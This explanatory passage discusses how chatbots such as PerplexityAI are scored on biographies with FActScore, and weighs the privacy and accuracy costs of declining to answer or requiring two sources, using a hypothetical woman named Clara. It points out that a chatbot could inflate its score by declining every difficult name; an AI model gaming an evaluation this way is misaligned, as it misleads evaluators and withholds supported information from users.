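The biographies PerplexityAI wrote contained about 41 statements each on average, of which roughly 29 were supported, 5 were unsupported and 7 were irrelevant. If the 17 biographies it declined to write had been typical, declining would have withheld nearly 500 supported statements to avoid about 85 unsupported ones. They were probably not typical, because systems tend to decline questions about obscure people, and answers about them contain more errors. FActScore does not count the withheld statements because it averages only over the answers a system gives, so a chatbot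 could raise its score by declining every difficult name.

Declining for lack of sources reveals less than a name filter's error message. The system declines for everyone about whom little is known, so a neighbor who gets no answer about Clara can't infer that she complained.

A developer might require two independent sources before the chatbot repeats any accusation. That would keep the chatbot from repeating the lone blog post about Clara, but it would also hurt people whose stories only one outlet has covered. Eastmere may have only one newspaper. In that case, the chatbot would also leave out the accusation against the contractor, and with it most of the reason Clara deserves credit.
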